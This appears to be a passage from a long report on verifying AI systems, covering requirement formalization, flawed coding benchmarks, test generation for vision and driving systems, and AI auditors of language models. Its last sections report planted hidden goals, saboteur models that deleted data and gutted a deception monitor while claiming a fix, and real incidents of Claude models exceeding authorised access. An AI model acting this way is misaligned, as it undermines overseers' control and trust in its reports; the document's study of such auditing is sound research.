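| A temporal operator is missing | 18 |

The models did worst on a short requirement that allows a manual override except under two special conditions; only 17% of the translations were correct. One model wrote, in effect, "if automatic mode is on and neither special condition holds, the override is permitted". An "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. When a special condition holds, the first part is false, so the formula is satisfied and a verifier would pass the system even if it permits the forbidden override.

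Some evidence supports REACT's design. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) found that going through FRET's restricted English improved accuracy, and cites other work that puts the gain from such intermediate steps at 18–43%. But in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), accuracy clearly fell as the specifications became more complex.

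In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to translate 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean. They counted a translation as faithful if Lean accepted it as well formed and two language models each gave it at least 9 out of 10. This rule agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases.

An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced well-formed Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed as faithful. People reviewed all the rejected translations and confirmed that most were wrong. An agent that revises its code until Lean accepts it may end up with a different theorem. Giving the agent Lean's error messages raised the share of well-formed translations by 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points came from translations that failed the faithfulness test.

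In one case, the original statement is that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the translated conditions but doesn't contain the identity, so the translated theorem is false. Three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 points.

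GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did much better without any tools. GPT-5.2, the only judge this time, accepted each model's translations of 83% of the statements. Two AI models then reviewed the 54 rejections and attributed only 4 to translation errors and most of the others to mistakes by GPT-5.2. However, nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and both translating models may have seen the textbooks during training.

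### Translating back

A common way to check a formal statement is to translate it back into English. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), a language model translates a rule into logic and back into English, then translates that English into logic again. A solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent.

They tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. According to a separate language model, the meaning of the English had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as much where the logical versions disagreed as where they agreed, so the check does detect some changes in meaning. But if the model reads "unless" as "and not" when translating into logic, and writes "and not" when translating back into English, the two versions will agree and both may be wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore call agreement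 necessary but not sufficient. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), all 64 requirements for a dialysis machine passed the round-trip check, which could mean that every translation was faithful or that the check was too lenient.

Amster and colleagues built a tool, also called claimcheck, that tries to keep the requirement from biasing how a model reads the specification. A model that has just read "sort a list" tends to interpret the specification as describing sorting. In claimcheck, one model describes the specification in English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares that description with the requirement. For a program that should remove the first element of a list, the first model wrote that the specification keeps everything except the last element, and the second model spotted the mismatch.

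Averaged over faithful and defective pairs, claimcheck judged 88% to 93% correctly, depending on the formal language. A single model given both sides and the same list of harmless differences to ignore judged 83% to 89% correctly. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On Lean statements, however, claimcheck missed 11.6% of defects, while the single model missed 4.1%. With the strongest judge, claimcheck's advantage over a single model almost disappeared. Many of the defects were artificial, such as a negated theorem, so the rates may differ for mistakes that language models make on their own.

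*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) compares translations into two formal languages with different structures, without involving the user. This should expose errors that depend on the notation. It will be less useful where the English is ambiguous and both translations contain the same misreading.

### Test suites as specifications

Most software has no formal specification, and developers treat a set of tests as the working definition of correct behaviour. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for AI models that write code, also defines correctness by tests. Each of its 500 problems gives a model a bug report or feature request from a real project, and the model's change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. Three engineers checked each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

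OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, which covered the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. Of the 138 problems, 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned. In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", so any solution that uses another name fails. Other tests covered extra work. One problem describes a single bug to fix, but its tests check the fixes for three.

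Faulty tests can also reward a model for recalling details that the problem description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled a name the tests required from the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems. AI agents investigated each one by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged problem.

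| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Problems examined closely | 138 | 286 |
| Found faulty | 82, by engineers | 200, by agents and a researcher; 249, by engineers |
| Share of the whole set | at least 16% | 27% or 34% |

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken and no longer recommends the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes an independent audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the problems unsolvable.

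The first audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it was bound to find mainly tests that reject good solutions. Tests that accept bad solutions matter most to anyone who relies on a pass, but they are more likely among the problems that models pass, which the first audit did not examine. In the second audit, engineers identified these lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all the problems, and the reviewing agents did so in 4.1%.

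### Who can say what a requirement means

*Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that the user is the only oracle for whether a specification is correct. A tool can compare a specification with tests, code or another specification, but each of these is also somebody's attempt to express what the user wants. In the override example, logic can establish that the formula permits an override under the special conditions, but only the people responsible for the system can say whether they want that.

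AI can help those people notice questions they may have missed. In the dialysis study, a solver run on machine-translated requirements exposed defects that had been hidden in the English. Zhang and colleagues had AI models review the rejected Lean translations, and the models found two errors that most of the human reviewers had missed. Lean confirmed both. One translation had dropped the condition that a is at most b, without which the statement is false. OpenAI reports that AI models now make it practical to find benchmark faults that were once too expensive to look for.

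These successes mostly involve texts that contain contradictions or that somebody can compare with an original. Omissions from a requirement are harder to notice, as the agents' lower count of lenient tests suggests. A language model might well generate the question of whether SMIRK's specification should also cover people lying on the road, but a carmaker and a road-safety regulator could answer it differently.

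## AI-generated tests and the real defects they find

Some failures violate any sensible version of a system's specification, such as a car driving into a pedestrian it could have avoided. The hard part is finding the situations where this happens. SMIRK's developers used a fixed rule to pick 25 simulated encounters from 2,430 combinations. An AI verifier can instead use the result of each test to choose the next one, over thousands of tests.

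### What counts as a real defect

Test generators report failures automatically, for example whenever two simulated vehicles touch. Such a report is evidence of a real defect only under certain conditions:

- The input can occur in use. A picture of coloured dots that the detector takes for a person doesn't count.
- The failure happens again when somebody repeats the test.
- The failure breaks a requirement. No car can avoid every driver who swerves into its path at the last moment, so some collisions are not the car's fault.
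- The failure matters outside the simulator. It may not if the simulated brakes are weaker than the real ones.

### Changing images until a network fails

Programmers have long tested ordinary software by fuzzing, or feeding it randomly altered inputs. A guided fuzzer keeps any altered input that makes the program run code no earlier input reached, then alters that input further. *TensorFuzz* (2018) applied guided fuzzing to neural networks.

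A network runs much the same code for every image, so the fuzzer needs another measure of progress. One candidate was neuron coverage, the share of a network's nodes that at least one test activates. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as the counterpart of statement coverage, which counts the lines of a program that the tests have run. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced the measure along with a test generator. The generator takes several networks trained for the same task and changes an image until their outputs differ, while also trying to activate unused nodes. If the outputs differ on a valid image, at least one network must be wrong, so nobody has to supply the right answer. A standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits activated only 57.7% to 83.6% of the nodes in three networks, which suggested that ordinary tests left much of a network unexplored.

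But full coverage can leave a simple fault undetected. Take the two-input network that computes the distance between x₁ and x₂, and suppose that one of its weights is 0.5 instead of 1:

y = ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 activates the first node, and x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 activates the second. The network correctly outputs 1 both times. These two tests therefore achieve 100% coverage without a failure, yet the network returns 0.5 instead of 0 for x₁ = x₂ = 1.

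Researchers later proposed finer measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines several, including one that divides the range of values each node took during training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. The title of *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives a discouraging result for such measures. Dola (2021) added in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* that invalid inputs can inflate coverage. For example, an image of noise may activate nodes that no street scene would, which raises the score without improving the tests.

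Recent work has moved away from counting activated nodes. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2026 that neural coverage gives limited evidence about the safety of a whole system. Mavridou and colleagues propose counting which conditions, such as types of weather or times of day, appear in the test images, and using an image generator to produce new images from the written requirements. Engineers can use a gap in this count to choose the next test. If no images show rain at night, they can add some, whereas knowing that node 4,711 never activated doesn't show them what to add.

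### How many generated images show real failures

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, checked what five test generators produce. Each generator started from images of a handwritten 5, a house number 5 or a pizza, and altered them until a network gave a different answer. The researchers collected 100 images per generator for each kind of digit and 20 for pizza, then asked people what the images showed, with two people per image.

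The generators differ in how they make test images. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use a generative model, a network trained to produce new images resembling its training data, and change the internal numbers from which it makes the image. DeepJanus redraws the digit as an outline, then bends it.

A failure is genuine only if the image still shows a 5 or a pizza. Riccio and Tonella report percentages at each stage, which convert into these counts of confirmed misclassifications:

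| Generator | Handwritten digits (of 100) | House numbers (of 100) | Pizza photographs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 69 | 41 | 17 |
| DLFuzz | 98 | 35 | 19 |
| Sinvad | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| Feature Perturbations | 50 | 28 | 20 |
| DeepJanus | 89 | 4 | not tried |

People confirmed only 114 of the 500 reported failures on house numbers. The counts leave out images whose validity the two people disagreed about, so the true numbers may be somewhat higher.

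Most of Sinvad's house-number images looked plausible. People agreed that 67 of them showed a digit, but only 6 of those still showed a 5. In one image, the generator had turned the 5 into what people read as a 1. A network that answers "1" for such an image is right, but the test records a failure because it assumes the digit hasn't changed.

Changing pixels slightly is safer in this respect, as DLFuzz's 98 confirmed digits show. But Riccio and Tonella note that such changes rarely occur in the real world unless the camera malfunctions. They consider these tests more relevant to security, where an attacker might alter an image on purpose. Many of the 98 would therefore meet every condition for a real defect except mattering in use.

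Checking thousands of images by hand is slow, so the study also tested two automated validators. Each is a neural network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. If the rebuilt image is poor, the validator rejects the original as unlike the training data. The validators accepted 84% of the images and matched human judgments 78% of the time.

The validators rejected some valid inputs and accepted some invalid ones. One rejected 59 of 99 valid digits from DLFuzz, apparently because the backgrounds were no longer completely black. Both accepted every photograph from Sinvad, although human assessors agreed on 10 of these and rejected 4 of the 10. The validators had learned the textures of real photographs so well that they could reconstruct even a meaningless patchwork of them. They also can't detect when a test generator has turned one digit into another, because a convincing 1 resembles their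 training data as much as a convincing 5 does.

Image generators have improved a great deal since 2022, which should reduce the number of meaningless pictures, but the labels still need checking. If an engineer asks for a child at dusk and the generator draws a traffic cone, a detector that reports no pedestrian is correct, even if the image is labeled as showing a child.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

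Testing a driving or control component requires a sequence of events rather than a single image. Reinforcement learning suits this task because it trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that lead to high rewards. Engineers let the agent control the component's surroundings and reward it when the component fails or comes close to failing.

*Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (2021) used an agent that drives the car in front of the one under test. Its reward is 1 divided by the time gap between the cars in seconds, capped at 100, so a gap of two seconds earns 0.5 and a gap of a tenth of a second earns 10. Earlier work with the same framework exposed more than 11,000 collisions in learned vehicle controllers. The number of defects could be much smaller, because a single defect, such as always braking too late at high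 speed, could account for thousands of collisions.

An agent rewarded only for collisions may also settle on absurd ones. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore have the agent look for the most likely path to a failure. They apply the method to aircraft, where the failure is a near mid-air collision, meaning that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The agent's reward has three parts:

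- a fixed bonus if the encounter ends in a near-collision;
- otherwise, a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft;
- at every step, the logarithm of the probability of what just happened.

The distance penalty indicates when the agent is getting closer to a failure. The logarithms steer the agent towards likely events rather than unlikely ones, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. If one near-collision needs three pilot actions with a probability of 0.1 each, and another needs a single action with a probability of 0.0001, the logarithms add up to −6.9 for the first and −9.2 for the second. The first total is higher, which steers the agent towards the first near-collision, and that one is ten times as likely.

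Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that issues instructions to pilots to climb or descend. ACAS X selects these instructions from tables that engineers computed in advance, not with a neural network, but the search treats the system as a closed box, so it would work the same way on a neural network. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototypes as compiled programs, and outsiders could not read or reset their internal state. The researchers therefore let the agent choose only the seeds, the starting numbers from which a computer generates its random events. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so anyone with the simulator can replay a failure exactly.

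The search builds a tree of seeds. In each run, it follows branches that have scored well, gives some preference to branches it has rarely tried, and completes the encounter at random. The run's score then updates every branch it followed. The search did 2,000 runs from each of 100 starting positions, taken from a statistical model of US air traffic, and found near-collisions from 18 of those positions.

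A typical case involves the pilots' delay in responding, which the simulator sets at five seconds for the first instruction. ACAS X tells the higher of two aircraft to climb, but the aircraft cross in altitude before its pilot reacts, so the climb now leads towards the other aircraft. It is debatable whether such cases are defects. Lee and colleagues describe several of them as extremely unlikely in practice. Warning pilots earlier would prevent some near-collisions but cause more unnecessary alerts, and the system's designers have to decide which they prefer.

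With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions, and some of these came from a clear fault. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. In rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and were left with identical instructions, which kept them at the same height as they converged. The search found this flaw without being told about it. The ACAS X team confirmed that they already knew about the issue, and Lee and colleagues report that the team was working on it.

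The method can also compare two versions of a system. The agent runs two simulators with the same seeds and earns its bonus only when the new system fails and the old one doesn't. In a search from 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 near-collisions that ACAS X allowed and its predecessor, TCAS, avoided, and these came from 10 of the positions. When the bonus was reversed, it found 39 that TCAS allowed and ACAS X avoided, from 22 positions. This is consistent with large simulations of ordinary encounters, in which ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near-collisions. The search alone could not have shown that reduction, because an agent that looks for failures finds them more often than pilots would meet them, and its success rate therefore doesn't measure how often accidents would happen.

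### Making crashes frequent without distorting their rate

Engineers can recover an accident rate from biased tests if they know how biased the tests were. Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes hard in 1 of every 10,000 runs in natural traffic, and the car under test crashes in one fifth of those runs and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.00002, or one crash in 50,000 runs. An engineer who simulates 1,000 runs will almost certainly see no crashes.

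Now let the vehicle ahead brake hard in half of all test runs. In 1,000 runs there will be about 500 with hard braking and 100 crashes. The raw crash rate of 10% is far too high, so the engineer gives each crash a weight:

natural probability / test probability = 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002.

The weighted crash rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00002, which is the true value. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

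The method can give a wrong estimate when the test traffic omits or underrepresents a cause of crashes. Suppose the car also crashes half the time when a motorcycle passes between the lanes, which happens in 1 natural run out of 50,000. This raises the true crash rate to 0.00003. If the test traffic contains no motorcycles, weighting cannot account for these crashes, and the estimate stays at 0.00002. If motorcycles appear in one test run per million, a crash involving one has a weight of 20. Most sets of 1,000 runs won't include such a crash, and a set that does will give an estimate of about 2%, hundreds of times too high. The average over a great many sets would be right, but engineers normally have only one set.

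In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to choose the test probabilities. At each moment, their method identifies the vehicle that poses the greatest danger to the car under test. A neural network sets the probability that this vehicle makes a hostile move, such as cutting in, while all the others drive naturally. The network is rewarded for making the final estimate precise rather than for causing as many crashes as possible.

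In a simpler trial, ordinary reinforcement learning failed to train an agent to cause crashes, because almost nothing happens in most moments of driving and the agent had too little to learn from. The agent learned after Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments, 99.3% of the total, from its training data.

They compared the resulting traffic with natural traffic on a simulated two-lane highway, over runs of 400 metres:

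| | Natural traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 234 million | 3.15 million |
| Crash rate before weighting | 0.000000158 | 0.00321 |
| Crashes (runs × rate) | about 37 | about 10,100 |
| Average weight of a crash | 1 | about 0.00005 |

After weighting, the crash rates in natural and learned traffic agreed within the precision of the experiment, both overall and by type of crash. Estimating the rate to within 30% took about 190 million runs in natural traffic and 91,000 in learned traffic, roughly 2,100 times fewer. Without further training, the learned traffic also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving model.

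In one variant of the training, the network learned from the traffic it was itself producing. Crashes became more and more frequent, but the weighted estimate came out too low, which made the car look safer than it was. An engineer who judged the method by the number of crashes would have preferred this variant.

The estimate is "unbiased" only in the sense that it matches, on average, what the simulator's natural traffic would give, so any error in that traffic carries over to the estimate. For example, Feng and colleagues modelled other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather.

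The researchers then tested a physical Lincoln MKZ, running the open-source driving software Autoware, in virtual traffic on a highway track and an urban track in Michigan. Measuring the crash rate to the same precision took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million in natural traffic. These crashes did not depend on a simulated version of the car, which is an advance over purely virtual tests. The tests still don't show how often the same crashes would happen with physical vehicles on the road, and a crash rate doesn't identify the fault in Autoware that an engineer would have to repair.

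Later work builds on this approach. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), the dangerous vehicle's behaviour is a mixture of natural driving and moves that a simplified model rates as critical. Including natural driving limits the damage when that model is wrong. If natural driving makes up 10% of the mixture for a decision, no move can be more than ten times rarer in the tests than in real traffic, so the decision's weight cannot exceed 10. But the weights of successive decisions multiply, so the weight of a whole run can be larger. *TeraSim* (2025) puts more emphasis on discovering failures that a fixed list of scenarios would miss. It is designed to produce several improbable events in a row and to adapt to the vehicle under test.

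### Scenarios from crash records and language models

Traffic models learn mostly from normal driving, in which crashes are rare, so some researchers start from crash records. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) reports that a generator based on human crash data raised three collision rates in one-way traffic: from 1.7% to 20%, from 2.9% to 15%, and from 4.5% to 7.9%. This makes testing faster, but some of the extra collisions may be impossible for any driver to avoid.

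*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) adds a vision-language model. Given an ordinary driving scene and statistics on crash types, the model picks an interaction between nearby road users that could plausibly turn dangerous. A separate generator, trained on normal driving, then produces the vehicles' movements. The researchers tested five driving planners, the components that choose a car's path, in the resulting scenarios. The scenarios separated the safer planners from the less safe ones more clearly than the original scenes did.

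Using a language model to pick which interactions to simulate is sensible because its mistakes do limited harm. If it picks an implausible interaction, the engineers waste a test or discard a crash, but the simulator still determines whether the vehicles collided.

A language model can't readily supply the natural probability of the scenarios it writes, which is the numerator of the importance weight. If a planner crashes in 30 of 100 such scenarios, engineers have 30 cases to investigate, but they can't tell from this result how often the car would crash on the road.

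### When the search finds nothing

An engineer can check any reproducible counterexample without trusting the agent that found it. Here, the engineer can confirm a near-collision by replaying the seeds, but there is nothing to replay when the search finds none. Lee and colleagues say that for the 82 two-aircraft encounters where this happened, they can't tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search missed one.

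They also ran an experiment showing that a test can find no failures in a system that has them. They gave their search and ordinary random simulation the same computing time on the same kind of encounter. Random simulation found no near-collisions, even with all the available time. Their search found some and kept finding more as its time increased, so it had probably not found everything either.

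Researchers sometimes treat a search that finds no failures as proof of safety. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* reports that a hostile lead vehicle caused collisions with one small network but not with two larger ones, and concludes that the larger ones "can be considered safe even in safety-critical edge cases". The collisions show that the small network has a problem. The lack of collisions with the larger networks shows only that this agent, with this reward and this amount of training, did not make them crash. The agent controlled a single vehicle ahead, so it could not test how the networks respond when a vehicle cuts in from the side.

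A search that finds no failures is informative once someone has measured what share of failures the method finds. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Rui Zhou, 2025) measured this for a conventional search algorithm, testing Baidu's Apollo driving software in scenarios drawn from reconstructions of real crashes in China. The algorithm found 96.83% of the crash scenarios and 84% of all safety-critical scenarios. Random testing and two other algorithms found considerably fewer of the safety-critical ones.

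These percentages count scenarios, not defects. Such a search is very unlikely to miss a defect that causes crashes in hundreds of scenarios. But it could have missed a defect entirely if all the crash scenarios that defect causes are among the 3.17% it didn't find. The figures also apply only to Apollo and the crash types in the database, and another driving system may fail in narrower or stranger circumstances.

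Seeded defects offer a more direct measurement. To test whether a test generator would detect that SMIRK's detector overlooks children, engineers could retrain the detector with most of the children removed from its training images and see whether the generator reports the problem. How useful the resulting detection rate is depends on which defects they choose. Removing most of the children creates a large, obvious fault, and a generator that finds it every time may still miss a detector that overlooks only children partly hidden by a parked car.

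## AI judges and auditors of language models

Researchers already run seeded-defect experiments on language models, in which they train a fault into a model and see whether an AI verifier finds it. Known faults are especially useful here because no simulator records whether an answer was honest. People can judge honesty, but a widely used model produces far more text than they can read, so developers leave much of the judging to other language models.

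### Judges, critics and auditing agents

Suppose an airline uses a language model to handle refunds. The simplest AI verifier for it is a judge, a second language model that receives a conversation and a rubric and returns a score or a verdict. The rubric is a written list of criteria, for example that the model must confirm the amount before paying and must not invent rules. A judge evaluates only the conversations it receives, so it cannot find faults that don't appear in them.

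A critic points to a specific fault, such as a fee the customer never agreed to, and a person decides whether the fault is real. OpenAI's agents played roughly this role in its audit of SWE-bench Pro. A critic's false alarm takes up the reviewer's time but does not determine the verdict. A fault the critic overlooks stays hidden unless the reviewer also reads the whole conversation.

An auditing agent creates the conversations itself. Petri, an open-source tool, starts from a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to try. An investigator model expands it into a conversation with the target, the model under test. The investigator plays the user and makes up the results when the target tries to use a tool. A judge then scores the transcript. Anthropic runs a similar audit on its own models before release. According to hugobowne's *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary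 of the method, the company runs about 2,300 sessions per model from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and scores some 30 aspects of behaviour. The investigator can also rewind a conversation and try something else.

Such an agent is both a test generator and an oracle. It can miss a defect because it never creates the situation that triggers it, or because the judge fails to detect it in the evidence.

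### What agreement with people hides

Suppose people have read 1,000 of the airline model's conversations and found a defect in 20 of them. A judge then gives its verdict on the same conversations:

| | Judge passes | Judge flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found a defect | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| People found no defect | 931 | 49 | 980 |

The false-pass rate, the share of defective conversations that the judge passes, is 4/20 = 20%. The false-alarm rate, the share of correct conversations that it flags, is 49/980 = 5%. The judge agrees with people on 16 + 931 = 947 of the 1,000 conversations, or 94.7%.

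But as with the verifier that passed every version of the pedestrian detector, a judge that passed everything would score even higher, agreeing with people 98% of the time.

Researchers often use Cohen's kappa instead, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement the judge and the people would reach if each handed out their passes and flags at random. The judge in the table passes 93.5% of the conversations and the people pass 98%, so

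pₑ = 0.935 × 0.98 + 0.065 × 0.02 ≈ 0.918,

and κ is about 0.36. For the judge that passes everything, κ is 0. Kappa still combines two kinds of error in one number, so a developer who mainly fears false passes needs the two rates separately. Neither rate is better than the human labels behind it, and a judge may share blind spots with the model it judges or favour text that resembles its own.

### Auditors tested on planted behaviours

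Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, tested three agents that Anthropic was using in its own audits. One had to uncover a hidden goal in a model trained to keep it secret. Marks and colleagues had earlier given the same task to four human teams, and three succeeded. The agent succeeded in 13% of its attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. When the researchers ran many copies and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They had used this task while developing the agent, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

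Another agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. The third agent searched for worrying behaviour without knowing what to look for, and found seven of ten planted behaviours. It produced many possibly worrying transcripts that a person then had to read, so it is closer to a critic than to a judge.

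In a larger experiment, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary answers, while others appear only in certain contexts, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways and combined each way with two kinds of training against admitting the behaviour, which made 56 models.

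The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged that any of the guesses was correct.

| What the auditor could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations held by Petri | 30.9% |
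| Chat, plus one other way of drawing text from the target | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same, with a helper model that writes many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat, plus internal access used to steer the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The auditor's other ways of drawing text from the target include writing the first words of the target's reply and having the target write the user's next message. The auditor benefited little from these tools until a helper used them on its behalf. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

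The five tools for accessing a model's internal activity made little difference to the auditor's success overall. On average, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one of the four training groups, barely changed it in another, and lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points in the other two. Steering the targets towards honesty did harm because they often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

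Results also varied widely by behaviour:

| Planted behaviour | Chat only | With another tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information when users might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64, with Petri's summaries |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64, with Petri's summaries |
| Argues against AI regulation (one model) | 1 of 16 | 8 of 16, with a tool that splits internal activity into nameable features; 15 of 16, with helper-written openings for the target's replies |
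| Gives only praise to Anthropic researchers (two models) | rarely | 29 of 32, when the target wrote the user's messages |

In the last case, the target made up users who said they worked at Anthropic. This gave the auditor the idea of comparing how the target treated people from different companies. Chat alone was enough to find behaviours that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery and self-promotion.

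The target's training affected the auditor's success as much as the choice of tools did. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest of the four training groups and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who tested an auditor only on the easiest group would badly overestimate how well it works.

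These are detection rates only. Every target had a planted behaviour, the auditor had instructions to find one, and it could make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty. The experiment doesn't show how often the same auditor would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none.

### A blind test with clean models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether an audit could distinguish saboteurs from clean models. They trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which damaged Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. Two clean models had no such training. The researchers ran Anthropic's internal version of Petri with the settings Anthropic uses for real releases, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who normally evaluates such audits then had two hours to identify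 the saboteurs and classified all five models correctly.

In one transcript, the auditing agent asked a saboteur to repair a crashing program that scans language model outputs for signs of deception. The saboteur emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported that it had fixed the problem.

Without the human reviewer, the audit exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The summaries of individual transcripts almost always described the evidence against the other two correctly, but the agent lost it when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report. Average scores can also hide such evidence. In a hypothetical set of 2,000 transcripts, if 20 score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.08, which would be easy to miss. The reviewer found most of the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

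The two clean models were also more erratic than the models Anthropic sells, so the saboteurs' scores did not stand out from theirs. A comparison with the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 would have automatically flagged all three saboteurs, but also both clean models. The reviewer put the chance that each clean model was a saboteur at well above zero but under 50%. Five models are far too few to estimate the rate of false alarms or of missed saboteurs. The test was also easier because none of the saboteurs had been trained to hide what they did.

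Petri's results in *AuditBench* suggest that it is also limited by the situations it tests. Its standard seed instructions mostly describe opportunities for serious sabotage, and an auditor that read Petri's summaries tended to pursue hypotheses about self-preservation instead of exploring on its own. Bloom, a related tool, generates tests of a behaviour from a seed description, but Sheshadri and colleagues note that its developers validated it on only a small set of models with planted behaviours.

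### Defects nobody planted

No one has a complete list of the real defects in a language model, so a detection rate for them can't be calculated. Researchers can still compare the defects developers reported before release with those found later.

Tests before release turn up real problems. Bricken and colleagues say their searching agent found behaviours that Anthropic then described in the Claude 4 system card, the report published with a new model. In one of these, some conversations tended to drift into "spiritual bliss". Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that in longer conversations the new model did worse than its predecessor on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. When working as an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Several of these results come from tests of named risks, which are easier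 to run than an open-ended search.

Accidents revealed other problems. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, but had not foreseen what they would lead to once the models reached the open internet.

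That same month, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 called the model the company's most aligned to date on the automated audit. Such a ranking compares models on a fixed set of scenarios and does not measure behavior outside them. In September, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents.

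Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and working around restrictions on access to data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. It found them by reviewing what its models had done in evaluations and everyday work. The company said in a filing with the US financial regulator that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. It also said in the filing that AI systems assigned to assess other models have misbehaved.

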